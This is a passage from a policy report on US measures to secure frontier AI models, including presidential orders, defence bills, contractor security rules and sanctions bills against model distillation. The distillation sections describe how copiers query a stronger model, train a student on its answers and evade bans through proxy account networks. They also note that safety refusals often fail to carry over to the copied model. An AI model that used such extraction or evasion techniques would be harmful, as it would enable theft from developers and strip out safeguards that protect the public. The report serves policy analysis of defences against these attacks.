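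The memorandum also ordered the President's science adviser and budget director to draw up a roadmap by 3 September for giving national security agencies enough computing power. The roadmap should include new AI computing facilities with "appropriate high security requirements" and a range for testing AI in national security work. The memorandum does not define "high security" or require the White House to publish the roadmap, and the plans depend on funding from Congress.

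Such facilities, like the secure site that H.R. 3919 would have had the NSA study, would need guarded buildings, vetted staff and trustworthy suppliers. The site in the House bill was a place where the government might build the most dangerous AI systems, while the memorandum is meant to give agencies the means to use AI and does not order anyone to train a frontier model in these facilities. Still, an agency that learned to run large models securely could share its practical experience with private developers.

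To prevent sabotage, the memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that neither an adversary nor a company can disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which their missions depend. Unusually, this means the developer's own ability to switch off its model counts as a risk. An agency could remove that risk by running its own copy of the model, but someone would then have to guard the weights in one more place.

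Two further orders, also with a 3 October deadline, cover the government's own systems. Defence and intelligence officials had to write baseline AI security practices for national security agencies, and standard methods for testing AI, including high-security systems. Neither order sets requirements for a developer's internal research systems. Pentagon contractors face separate requirements under Section 1513 of the NDAA.

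Section 6601 is more likely than the memorandum to outlast the administration, because only Congress can remove the duty it creates, while a president can cancel a memorandum as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's. The memorandum has the deadlines and the more useful list of measures.

### Warning developers about attacks

Section 701 of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027, would give the AI Security Center 180 days to start a three-year pilot programme for regularly sharing intelligence and threat information with AI companies. The information could cover signs that a foreign state had broken into a company's network, attempts to extract a model's capabilities, and sabotage of models, training data or software. It could also cover foreign use of American AI for hacking, weapons design, surveillance or propaganda.

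Much of this intelligence would start out classified. The NSA would write procedures for removing sensitive details, so that companies could receive usable summaries without learning how the agency got the information. Companies could use the information only against malicious foreign activity, and could not share it outside the programme without permission. Anything they told the government would be exempt from public disclosure and would keep its trade secret protection. Without these safeguards, a developer may hesitate to report a break-in.

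The text limits the pilot to participants that supply AI models or the infrastructure behind them to an intelligence agency or the Pentagon. This is narrower than the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's description of the pilot as a programme for frontier AI developers. A developer without such a contract would get no warnings through the pilot, even if its weights were an attractive target for theft.

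The contract requirement matters because NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies may grant waivers of up to a year for purposes that include sharing threat intelligence. A developer that fell out with the government could lose its contracts and therefore its place in the pilot. The bill forbids the NSA to exclude a company for its political views, but that would not help a company that no longer met the bill's basic definition. Congress could solve this by dropping the contract requirement, since a foreign intelligence service will choose its targets by what they hold, regardless of who their customers are.

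Another flaw in the definition is that a participant must be "a United States citizen", which makes sense for an individual but is awkward for a company. The drafters presumably meant American companies and should say so, because most of the programme would make no sense if it were open only to individuals.

The pilot could not issue standards or best practices. The AI Security Center could use it to warn a developer that a foreign service was targeting its storage systems, but would have to give general recommendations for protecting those systems through other guidance, such as that under Section 6601. This separation would keep the pilot from becoming a form of indirect regulation, though it would be somewhat inconvenient.

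In practice, security clearances still limit what the government can tell AI companies about foreign spying. The committee wrote that it had repeatedly heard of a gap in the government's contact with leading AI companies on this subject. It favours faster clearances, or one-time permission to see particular secrets. One-time permission would help more in an emergency, when a security engineer may need to learn about an attack within hours.

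### The test-bed returns

Section 704 would revive the research test-bed that Congress left out in 2025. The AI Security Center would offer companies and academics subsidised access to it, and let them test commercial models before release if the vendor agreed. The Center could restrict what they published only to protect classified or proprietary information. The NSA would use the results to advise vendors on protecting their models and on keeping foreign states from using them for hacking, weapons or surveillance.

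Outside researchers might find weaknesses that a developer missed, and find them before a foreign intelligence service does. The risk depends on how they get access. The weights stay on the vendor's servers if researchers only send requests to the model there, but handing over the weights makes the test-bed another target. The bill calls for a secure environment but doesn't specify which kind of access to provide.

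The U.S. Senate text also conflicts with Section 6601, because both amend the same list in Section 6504. The Senate text would insert the test-bed as paragraph (3), which is now the guidance duty, and renumber the guidance duty as paragraph (4), a number another paragraph already has. The guidance duty would then cite the rules for the test-bed, and the rules for the guidance would cite the test-bed's paragraph.

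The drafters seem to have reused older wording. They also tell the NSA to rely on resources provided under Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. These mistakes would be easy to correct in the final negotiations. If left in, they would make a vague provision harder to follow, but they would not repeal the guidance duty.

### Flaws that the NSA finds itself

The NSA looks for software flaws partly to spy on other countries. When it finds one, officials from several agencies can decide whether to keep it secret for intelligence work or tell the software's maker, who can then fix it. This review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, follows a November 2017 policy document.

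Section 710 would give the NSA 90 days to assess whether the process works for AI flaws, including ways to poison a model, steal or extract it, or get round its safety measures. If it proved inadequate and the flaws deserved review, the agency would have 30 days to set up a suitable process. It would have to consult the CIA and the FBI.

The conflict of interest is sharp in AI because American and Chinese developers can use much of the same free software. Suppose the NSA found a flaw in a popular program for running models. Keeping it secret might let the agency read a Chinese laboratory's files, but it would leave American weights exposed to anyone else who found the flaw. Section 6601 requires the NSA to advise on protecting AI but doesn't specify which interest takes priority. Section 710 doesn't either, although it would at least make the agency explain to Congress how it chooses.

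The bill would also require the NSA to brief the committees on how many flaws AI systems are finding and whether attackers' faster discovery of them changes the case for disclosing them. It probably does, because a secret flaw is less useful to a spy agency, and more dangerous to leave unfixed, if other people's AI systems are likely to find it within weeks. Another question in the bill is whether vendors would receive more reports than they could handle if AI systems found many more flaws.

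### Intelligence assessments before exports

Weights can also reach an adversary without theft, when a company lawfully exports them to a customer who later loses them or passes them on. Section 709 would require the Director of National Intelligence to send the President and the intelligence committees a written assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of AI technology or the United States joined an agreement on AI with a foreign government.

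AI technology here means American model weights, chipmaking equipment, and the advanced chips and computers that Commerce already controls. Each assessment would examine the recipient country's own export controls, its ties to China and Russia, and the consequences if it passed the technology on. The committee says it knows of no formal mechanism for giving the President and Congress such an assessment before an important export decision, although Congress requires one in comparable cases. It adds that the effects of a bad decision are hard to reverse, which is true of weights.

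Section 709 is weak because it sets no minimum threshold for requiring an assessment. A licence for a small shipment of chips to a close ally would need the same assessment, and the same 90-day wait, as one for a vast data centre in a country with weak controls. That would slow exports that the bill states it is American policy to encourage, and take analysts' time away from the dangerous cases. The Commerce Department could still grant a licence regardless of the assessment. For model weights, the provision would apply only to exports that already need a licence, and Commerce abandoned its general licensing rule for weights in 2025.

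### Where the 2027 bills stand

These provisions are most likely to become law as part of the NDAA, as Section 6601 did. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reports that the committee approved its version on 4 June, after political arguments over issues including the Iran war. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists the bill as H.R. 8800, which the House narrowly passed in July.

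The two chambers were still working on the NDAA for 2027 in the autumn. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to the leaders of both Armed Services committees on 6 October. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the Senate's version, S. 4784, as the NDAA for 2027. Neither the NDAA nor the intelligence act for 2027 appears to have become law by 5 December 2026.

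The intelligence committees also have to reconcile their bills. According to ExecutiveGov, the House version would fund wider use of frontier models in intelligence collection and includes counterintelligence reforms. A late agreement would not be unusual, since in 2025 the House committee reported its bill only 20 days before the President signed the combined act. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, S. 4615 expires and its sponsors must start again, but Section 6601 stays in force.

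## Section 1513: security requirements for the Pentagon's AI contractors

Section 1513 of the 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it buys and put them into its contracts. This would make the rules compulsory for its contractors, whereas the NSA's guidance under Section 6601 is voluntary. The Pentagon does not appear to have published any such rules yet, even in draft. They may not cover a developer's most valuable models, because they apply only to AI that the Pentagon acquires.

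### From framework to contract

The Pentagon must first develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity practices for AI. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) lists the required subjects, including data poisoning, counterfeit parts, tampering, theft, accidental exposure, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The list covers sabotage as well as theft, but it mentions insider threats only among the Pentagon's own workforce, which would not include an engineer at a private company, such as Linwei Ding. The Pentagon could still add rules for contractors' staff, because the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security.

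The framework must also be risk-based, with protection matched to the harm that theft or tampering would do to national security or foreign policy. A model that can find unknown software flaws would need far more protection than a program that sorts maintenance records.

The Pentagon must build on two existing sets of rules as far as possible. The first is the NIST 800 series of computer security guidelines. One of these, SP 800-171, contains the 110 controls that defence contractors must apply when they hold sensitive but unclassified government information. The second is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), the Pentagon's programme for checking that contractors apply these controls.

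These rules are a poor fit for AI developers because they protect the government's information, and a commercial model's weights usually belong to the developer. A developer could pass a CMMC assessment of the computers that hold its Pentagon documents while keeping its weights on machines that no assessor had examined. To protect the weights, the Pentagon would have to extend the programme to the systems where developers train, store and run their models.

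The Pentagon must then amend its procurement regulations, the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), or "take other similar action", to make contractors follow the framework. The requirement applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under an agreement with the Pentagon. The Pentagon must tailor the requirements to each task, so a cloud company might have to secure its buildings and servers, and a developer its training data.

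A developer that supplies its model through another contractor may have no direct agreement with the Pentagon. The new rules would apply to that developer only if they made the main contractor pass the requirements on.

### Protection for the most capable systems

Section 1513 gives priority to the most capable AI systems, which attackers are likely to want most. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to what national security systems have. These are the computer systems the government uses for work such as intelligence, military command and weapons.

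This resembles RAND's SL5, which calls for the same level of protection that the government gives its most secret intelligence. But national security systems vary, and many don't hold anything that secret, so the Pentagon could set its top tier well below SL5 and still comply. The clause also covers only "cyber threat actors", so protection against bribery and physical entry would depend on the more general parts of the framework.

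The clause is hardest to apply when a developer sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to the public. Guarding the Pentagon's copy on an isolated network achieves little if a thief can take an identical file from the developer's commercial servers. The Pentagon could require strong protection for every copy, which might make it impossible for the developer to serve ordinary customers, or it could accept weaker protection. It could also commission a separate model, but that would be expensive and the model would probably lag behind commercial ones.

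### Weighing security against speed

When it writes the contract rules, the Pentagon must weigh the benefit of reducing security risks against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, interpret the provision as giving security risks at least as much weight as delay. They doubt that the Pentagon will strike the same balance, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared in his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 that "speed wins". They want Congress to check that the Pentagon does the analysis rigorously and takes threats such as tampering seriously.

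The comparison is difficult because delays are easier to see than prevented thefts. But the law also directs the Pentagon to consider American technological leadership, and a theft could set the country back by more time than the security measure that would have prevented it.

Harrigan puts the American lead at six to 12 months. If a theft would wipe out that lead, a security measure that delays a developer by one month is justified, counting only time, when it reduces the chance of theft by more than about 17 percentage points for a six-month lead (1 ÷ 6), or 8 points for a 12-month lead (1 ÷ 12). If the stolen model could also help someone build a biological weapon, a much smaller reduction would justify the delay. Nobody can measure these reductions precisely, so officials who already favour speed could easily choose assumptions that support it.

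### One developer, two models

The rules protect AI systems "acquired by the Department of Defense" and the components used to develop and deploy them, including weights, source code, training data, evaluation software, and details of the methods. For a model that the Pentagon buys, this definition is broad enough to cover algorithmic insights as well as files.

Consider a developer that sells model A to the Pentagon and keeps a stronger model, B, for its own research.

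| What the developer holds | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A's weights | Yes | The Pentagon has acquired A |
| Code and methods used to train both models | Yes | The developer used them to build A |
| A method used only for B | No | It played no part in building A |
| Text that B wrote for A's training | Yes | It is data used to develop A |
| B's weights, if B had no role in building A | No | The Pentagon has not acquired B |
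| B's weights, if B helped to train or test A | Unclear | B might count as a component involved in A's development |

The last case could be common, since developers use some of their internal models to speed up AI research. If B graded A's answers in safety tests, for example, B might count as software for evaluating A's trustworthiness. The Pentagon could specify in its rules whether B is covered, but the instruction to tailor them narrowly is a reason to leave B out.

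B might still benefit if the developer kept both models in the same guarded building or on the same storage system. But the developer could save money by moving A to a separate, compliant system and leaving B, the stronger model, where it was with less protection.

If the Pentagon bought B a year later, the rules would apply only from then on. That could be too late, because B would have been most valuable to a thief while it was ahead of everything on the market.

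The Pentagon's leverage also depends on how much a developer wants its business. The Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over contract terms in February 2026, and Mondaq reports that the June memorandum, NSPM-11, orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A developer that lost all its Pentagon contracts this way would no longer have to meet section 1513's requirements, and only duties that apply without a government contract, such as those in the FRONTIER Act, could cover it.

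### What the Pentagon has done

The Pentagon had to update the congressional defence committees on its progress by 16 June 2026, 180 days after enactment. The law does not require it to publish the update, and there is no public confirmation that the committees received one. A Washington Examiner opinion piece, *Binders won't stop bullets*, noted that the deadline had passed and argued that what the framework does now matters more than whether the Pentagon reports.

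Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes. The framework must include a timetable, but there won't be one until the Pentagon finishes the framework. CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 NDAA and took effect only in late 2025. If the AI rules took as long, they would take effect around the end of 2031.

The Pentagon has since suspended part of CMMC, the programme on which it is supposed to base these requirements. From 10 November 2026, CMMC's second phase would have required outside assessors to certify contractors that handle sensitive information. The Pentagon halted that phase on 13 July and began a 60-day review, according to Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026). The review should have ended around 11 September, but the Pentagon does not appear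 to have announced a result. Contractors must still apply the 110 controls and assess themselves, and the government can carry out some checks itself.

Section 1513 still applies despite this, because it requires the Pentagon to use existing programmes only to the extent possible. But without outside assessors, the Pentagon would depend largely on developers' own accounts of their security. Even an honest developer may overrate its defences against a state, because state hackers will try to leave no trace of a break-in.

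No draft contract rule for section 1513 appears to be public either. In 2026 the Department of Defense's *Class Deviation* revised the information security part of the Pentagon's procurement rules. This type of order changes the rules contracting officers must use without a full amendment to the regulations. The laws it cites concern Chinese military companies, but it took effect immediately, and the words "other similar action" in section 1513 might allow the Pentagon to introduce AI rules in the same way, with little warning to contractors.

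Section 1512, a companion provision, covers the Pentagon's own AI security. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives the same 16 June deadline for a department-wide policy against threats such as tampering, model extraction and malicious code hidden in model files. The Pentagon also had until 31 August to report to Congress on weaknesses in its current practices, including the use of unauthorised and foreign AI software. That report should help the Pentagon write the contract rules, but it too need not be public.

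### Contractors' objections and the replies

The main objection is cost. In the memo suspending CMMC's second phase, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wrote that prohibitive compliance costs and a severe shortage of assessors were driving small businesses and new entrants away from defence contracts. AI rules modelled on CMMC could do the same, and the burden would be heaviest for a young AI company with no compliance department and no other government customers across which to spread the expense.

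Contractors also risk penalties if they misstate their security. The Justice Department has used the False Claims Act, which punishes companies that deceive the government to get paid, against contractors that falsely certified compliance. Vague AI rules would increase the risk, because a company might sincerely but mistakenly believe it had met a standard such as protection "similar to" that of a national security system.

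Another complaint is that the requirements overlap. The Pentagon must separately write a framework by June 2027 for assessing the AI models it uses, including their security. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, proposed its own AI contract clause in February 2026. Password Protected's *GSA AI procurement rules would introduce new disclosure and use rights requirements* (2026) describes terms on data rights, disclosure and performance as well as security. According to BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*, contractors would have to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours and let the government use their systems for any lawful purpose. A developer might accept the security terms but reject the contract because of its other terms.

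Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA* includes section 1513. Supporters of the section can answer much of the complaint about cost by pointing to its text, which requires the Pentagon to consult industry and academia, tailor the rules and minimise their costs. The strictest protection would apply to the most capable systems, whose developers are mostly large companies that can afford it. Supporters can also argue that making security a condition of Pentagon contracts stops developers that spend heavily on it from losing that business to cheaper, careless rivals.

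Crowell & Moring expect that the Pentagon's security requirements may become a standard for the wider market because of the size of its purchases. This is plausible for methods and equipment, since a company that has built a secure storage system for one model can use it for others. It is less likely for measures that slow researchers down every day, because a developer has good reason to limit those to its Pentagon work.

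### What the 2027 defence bills would change

The Senate's NDAA for 2027, S. 4784, addresses several of these problems. The text in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) includes these sections:

- Section 1626 provides grants to help small businesses and new entrants pay for CMMC assessments.
- Section 1634 covers insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.
- Section 1642 covers security standards for the Pentagon's AI agents.
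- Section 1655 concerns prototypes of secure AI data centres.

Section 1634 would help fill the gap on insider threats at contractors, but its voluntary guidance is weaker than the contract rules Congress has already ordered. The prototypes may be more useful, because nobody yet knows how much the strongest protection would slow AI research, and a working site would give the Pentagon evidence for its cost comparison.

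The House proposals focus more on the Pentagon's own use of AI. The May 2026 subcommittee text in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800* would set up a programme to report and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the department. It would also create a framework for deploying new models quickly, with security as one element. Field (2026) finds in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the House bill is generally friendlier to industry and the Senate bill more rigid.

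Both bills also contain an intellectual property provision that worries contractors. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects that the government would receive broad rights to the technical data companies deliver, unless the companies could prove they were entitled to stricter limits. If this applied to model weights or design documents, the government might share them with other contractors, creating more copies that could be stolen.

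A separate bill would apply more directly to the unreleased model B. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June. It would require the Pentagon's frontier AI contractors to report stolen weights, attempted foreign intrusions and poisoned training data within 72 hours of discovery. The requirement would cover every model a contractor develops, including those it does not sell to the Pentagon. The Pentagon would pass the reports to the NSA's AI Security Center, among others, and notify Congress within seven days.

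Under this bill, the developer would have to report a theft of B's weights but would not have to protect them any better beforehand. Prompt reporting could still help the government warn other developers whom the same attackers might target. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

On 23 July 2026 the Senate withdrew a motion to begin considering its own NDAA, according to BillTrack50. The final act could drop any of these provisions. Section 1513 would remain law, but the Pentagon would still have no deadline for carrying it out.

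## The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act and other bills against distillation

Distillation can let a rival copy much of a model's capability even if the developer keeps the weights secure. Four bills introduced in 2026 address this kind of copying, but none has become law. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283, would have the government name the foreign companies responsible and consider sanctions against them. The Senate's BLADE Act would make those sanctions mandatory. The other two would let American developers cooperate against distillation and have a federal agency write voluntary guidance.

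### How distillation works

The copier starts with a model of its own, the student, which can already read and write. It then takes three steps:

1. It writes prompts that draw on an ability it wants, such as fixing faulty code, and sends them to a stronger model, the teacher.
2. It saves the answers and discards the bad ones. With code, it can find those by running the program.
3. It trains the student to give the same answers to the same prompts.

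In the third step, the copier adjusts the student's weights, written θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\right)$$

N is the number of saved prompt-answer pairs. In each pair, x is the prompt, y is the teacher's answer and T is the number of tokens in that answer. The term p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token adds about 2.3 to the sum if the student gives it a 10 per cent chance, but only about 0.1 if the student gives it 90 per cent.

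Illicit distillation uses the same calculation that developers use to train a model on text people wrote, so a law against it has to depend on how the copier got the original model's answers.

Copiers also use the teacher in ways this formula doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers against a scoring guide, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training the student. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a student examples of how to think through a problem. Other prompts produced new tasks for a student to practise on.

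Distillation copies only the behaviour that appears in the answers the distiller collects, without giving access to the original model's weights, architecture, code or training data. Someone who steals the weights gets every ability of the model, including those the thief never thought to test. Unlike a stolen copy, a distilled model may never have learned to refuse dangerous requests, since its maker has no reason to collect refusals. Just Security notes that safeguards do not reliably transfer to the new model along with capabilities.

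### The companies' evidence

OpenAI sent lawmakers a memo on 12 February 2026 accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Just Security reports that OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees wrote code to access American models. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*.

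Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. It accused three companies in February and a fourth in a June letter to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes the letter.

| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 across the first three companies | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically censored topics |
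| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | | Multi-step tasks, coding, operating a computer, interpreting images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | | Coding and the use of software tools |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering and multi-step reasoning |

The Alibaba campaign averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, but that was only about 26 per account, which a busy programmer could match. A limit on each account would therefore have done little to stop it. The copiers bought access from proxy services that resell accounts in bulk. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' prompts with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

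Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability. It then linked each campaign to a company through IP addresses, request metadata, and reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched the Moonshot metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

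These are good reasons to believe that the campaigns took place, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic has not released the underlying records. The company also has a commercial interest in hindering cheaper rivals and has long supported export controls on China.

### What the government adds, and the replies

The US government has backed the companies. A White House memo of 23 April 2026 described coordinated campaigns using tens of thousands of proxy accounts, according to ASIS International. The State Department then sent a cable telling its diplomats to raise the subject with other governments. TechRadar says the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3, but he did not explain how the government knew (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses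 Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

September's joint advisory on six Chinese companies was more specific, listing which American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, but called distillation itself a legitimate technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

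The accused companies have said little. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on Anthropic's letter, and Moonshot did not answer Johnson's questions in July. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's April accusations "pure slander".

It is harder to establish how much of these companies' progress comes from distillation. The agencies wrote that the campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. In November a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China found that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, a group that represents the companies being copied, testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18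 months to 4–6 months.

The amount of data collected suggests that distillation plays a narrower role. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens, the Alibaba campaign collected about 58 billion tokens, while developers typically begin by training a large model on trillions. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, so Moonshot must have done a lot of expensive training itself. Distillation probably matters most in the later stages of training, where fairly few good examples can teach a model to write software or carry out long tasks. A company with few chips could save months of work in those stages, but it could not build a frontier model from another model's answers alone.

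### What H.R. 8283 would punish

Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April 2026. The version cited here (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) protects "closed-source" models with American owners. To qualify, the owner must keep key technical information such as the weights private, set terms for using the model, and provide access through an interface it controls. The bill therefore does not cover distillation of models whose weights anyone can download.

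A "model extraction attack" means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to copy, develop, train or improve another model. The copier must also do at least one of the following:

- get round access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms of use that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs.

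Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of the queries, their focus on particular abilities, the use of coordinated accounts, or timing that matches another model's development. This would counter the defence that a company was only testing the model, although a legitimate heavy customer building its own AI product could look much the same.

The bill refers to "querying", so it would not cover an intruder who copies a model's weights, even though its opening statement of purpose mentions weights.

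Penalties would apply only to foreign "entities of concern". These include companies based in or controlled from China or Russia, and companies from other countries under American arms embargoes if the government designates those countries. They also include any other foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, so a French company could face sanctions for conduct for which an American company would risk only a lawsuit or a closed account.

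The bill would also cover foreign businesses that knowingly sell accounts to get around location restrictions. It exempts services that only help people in those countries reach the internet for free expression, which protects ordinary virtual private network providers.

### From assessment to sanctions

The government would have 180 days after enactment to identify the attackers and account sellers. It would also have to estimate how many attacks took place in the previous two calendar years, identify any foreign government agencies that helped, and evaluate detection methods. Within 210 days of enactment, it would have to send Congress a report and publish a guide to good defensive practice. Congress would get annual updates for three years, and developers could report attacks through a confidential channel.

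A public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" would name those who had carried out or directed attacks in the past year. Account sellers would appear on it only if they had directed an attack themselves, but they could still face the other penalties.

The first penalty would put a company on the Entity List, which would limit its access to American chips. A committee of several agencies would have to vote by day 210 on whether to add the attackers, but as introduced, the bill requires that vote only for entities identified in routine checks after the first assessment. If officials finished the assessment on day 180, the vote would cover only the next 30 days of findings and leave out the companies found in the assessment itself, the ones the bill was written to punish. The drafters may have meant to give those companies a chance to stop, but such an early deadline makes little sense for that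 purpose.

The second penalty does not have that gap. It would allow, but not require, the President to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze an attacker's property in the United States and forbid Americans to deal with it.

The government can already impose both penalties. The Commerce Department can add companies to the Entity List for acting against American security, and presidents regularly use the emergency powers law. H.R. 8283 would mainly add deadlines, an official finding about each company, and public pressure to act on that finding.

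### The committee vote and after

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to 0. The original text had split the work between the State and Commerce Departments, but before the vote the committee adopted an amendment from Huizenga that moved the State Department's duties to Commerce, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). FDD Action (2026), a lobbying group that supports the bill, was still describing the State Department's role at the end of June.

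The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the amended bill would cost $35 million through 2031, to cover five staff and information-sharing platforms. It expected penalties to affect very few people or companies and the cost to American business to be small. It made that estimate two weeks before Anthropic's letter about Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York. Cutting a company of that size off from the American financial system would affect far more investors and customers than sanctioning a start-up.

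The House does not appear to have voted on H.R. 8283 since the committee vote. Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action, and the proposal in June to attach the text to a larger House bill has not made it law. On 15 November, Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill, arguing that it would give the United States more time to develop AI safely.

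### The BLADE Act

Senator Bill Hagerty introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (S. 5252; U.S. Senate, 2026) on 5 August 2026 with his fellow Republican Tim Scott and the Democrats Andy Kim and Catherine Cortez Masto. The bill went to the Banking Committee, which Scott chairs.

Most of the text follows the House bill, with the same deadlines and nearly the same definitions. The main difference is that it requires the Commerce Department to add the attackers and account sellers to the Entity List by day 210, and requires the President to freeze their property. The President could waive either penalty for a particular company by certifying to Congress that the waiver was in the national interest and explaining why. The mandatory listing also covers companies from the first assessment, which closes the gap in H.R. 8283.

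*Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026) understates the bill by saying it would "authorize" controls and sanctions, a description that fits the House version better.

Mandatory penalties are a more credible threat than optional ones because a company could not count on trade talks to protect it. The White House published its April memo while President Trump was preparing for a trip to Beijing, where Axios reported he was expected to seek economic concessions. A president seeking concessions has an obvious reason not to use an optional power. But if a finding must lead to sanctions, officials may avoid making one. The waiver reduces that temptation, but using it requires a public explanation to Congress.

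The Senate drafters also replaced "such querying" with "such extraction" in the definition of an attack. The new wording could cover an intruder who breaks through technical controls, copies the weights and uses them to build another model. It is less likely to cover a thief who only runs the stolen model, because the definition requires that the purpose be to copy, develop, train or improve another model.

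### Cooperation and guidance

IAPS noted that competing developers may be reluctant to share information about suspicious accounts because antitrust law restricts cooperation between rivals, and neither sanctions bill removes this obstacle. A copier banned by one company can move to another.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act in July, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). The bill would let developers share information about theft, distillation and other listed threats, and coordinate their responses. They would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before acting together and would bear the burden of proof in a dispute. Price-fixing and boycotts would remain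 illegal, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026). Advance notice protects competition, but it could slow their response to a copier who can replace banned accounts within hours.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Whitesides and Pat Harrigan announced on 22 October, has no penalties. NIST would write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Johnson reports that NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the sharing that is normal among open models. NIST would also hold a roundtable on using AI to defend critical infrastructure.

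| | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act, S. 5252 | AI Cyber Defense Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the attack | Congress | Congress | NIST |
| Public list of attackers | Yes | Yes | No provision reported |
| Entity List | Agencies vote | Mandatory, with waiver | None |
| Freezing of property | Optional | Mandatory, with waiver | None |
| Defensive guidance | Within 210 days | Within 210 days | Voluntary standards |
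| Last known step | Committee approval, 43–0 | Referred to committee | Introduced |

The NIST bill overlaps with the sanctions bills, because either of those would require the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, to publish defensive guidance. The NIST bill's advantage is that technical specialists would write the definition and could revise it as methods changed. A definition that can change suits guidance better than penalties, since a company should be able to find out in advance what it can be punished for.

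Harrigan backs the bill because he is concerned that China may be choosing to stay a few months behind while American companies pay for the research, and that it plans to invest heavily and overtake them if the American market falters. This would explain why China still copies American models despite having strong researchers of its own, but Harrigan did not claim he could prove it.

### Is distillation theft?

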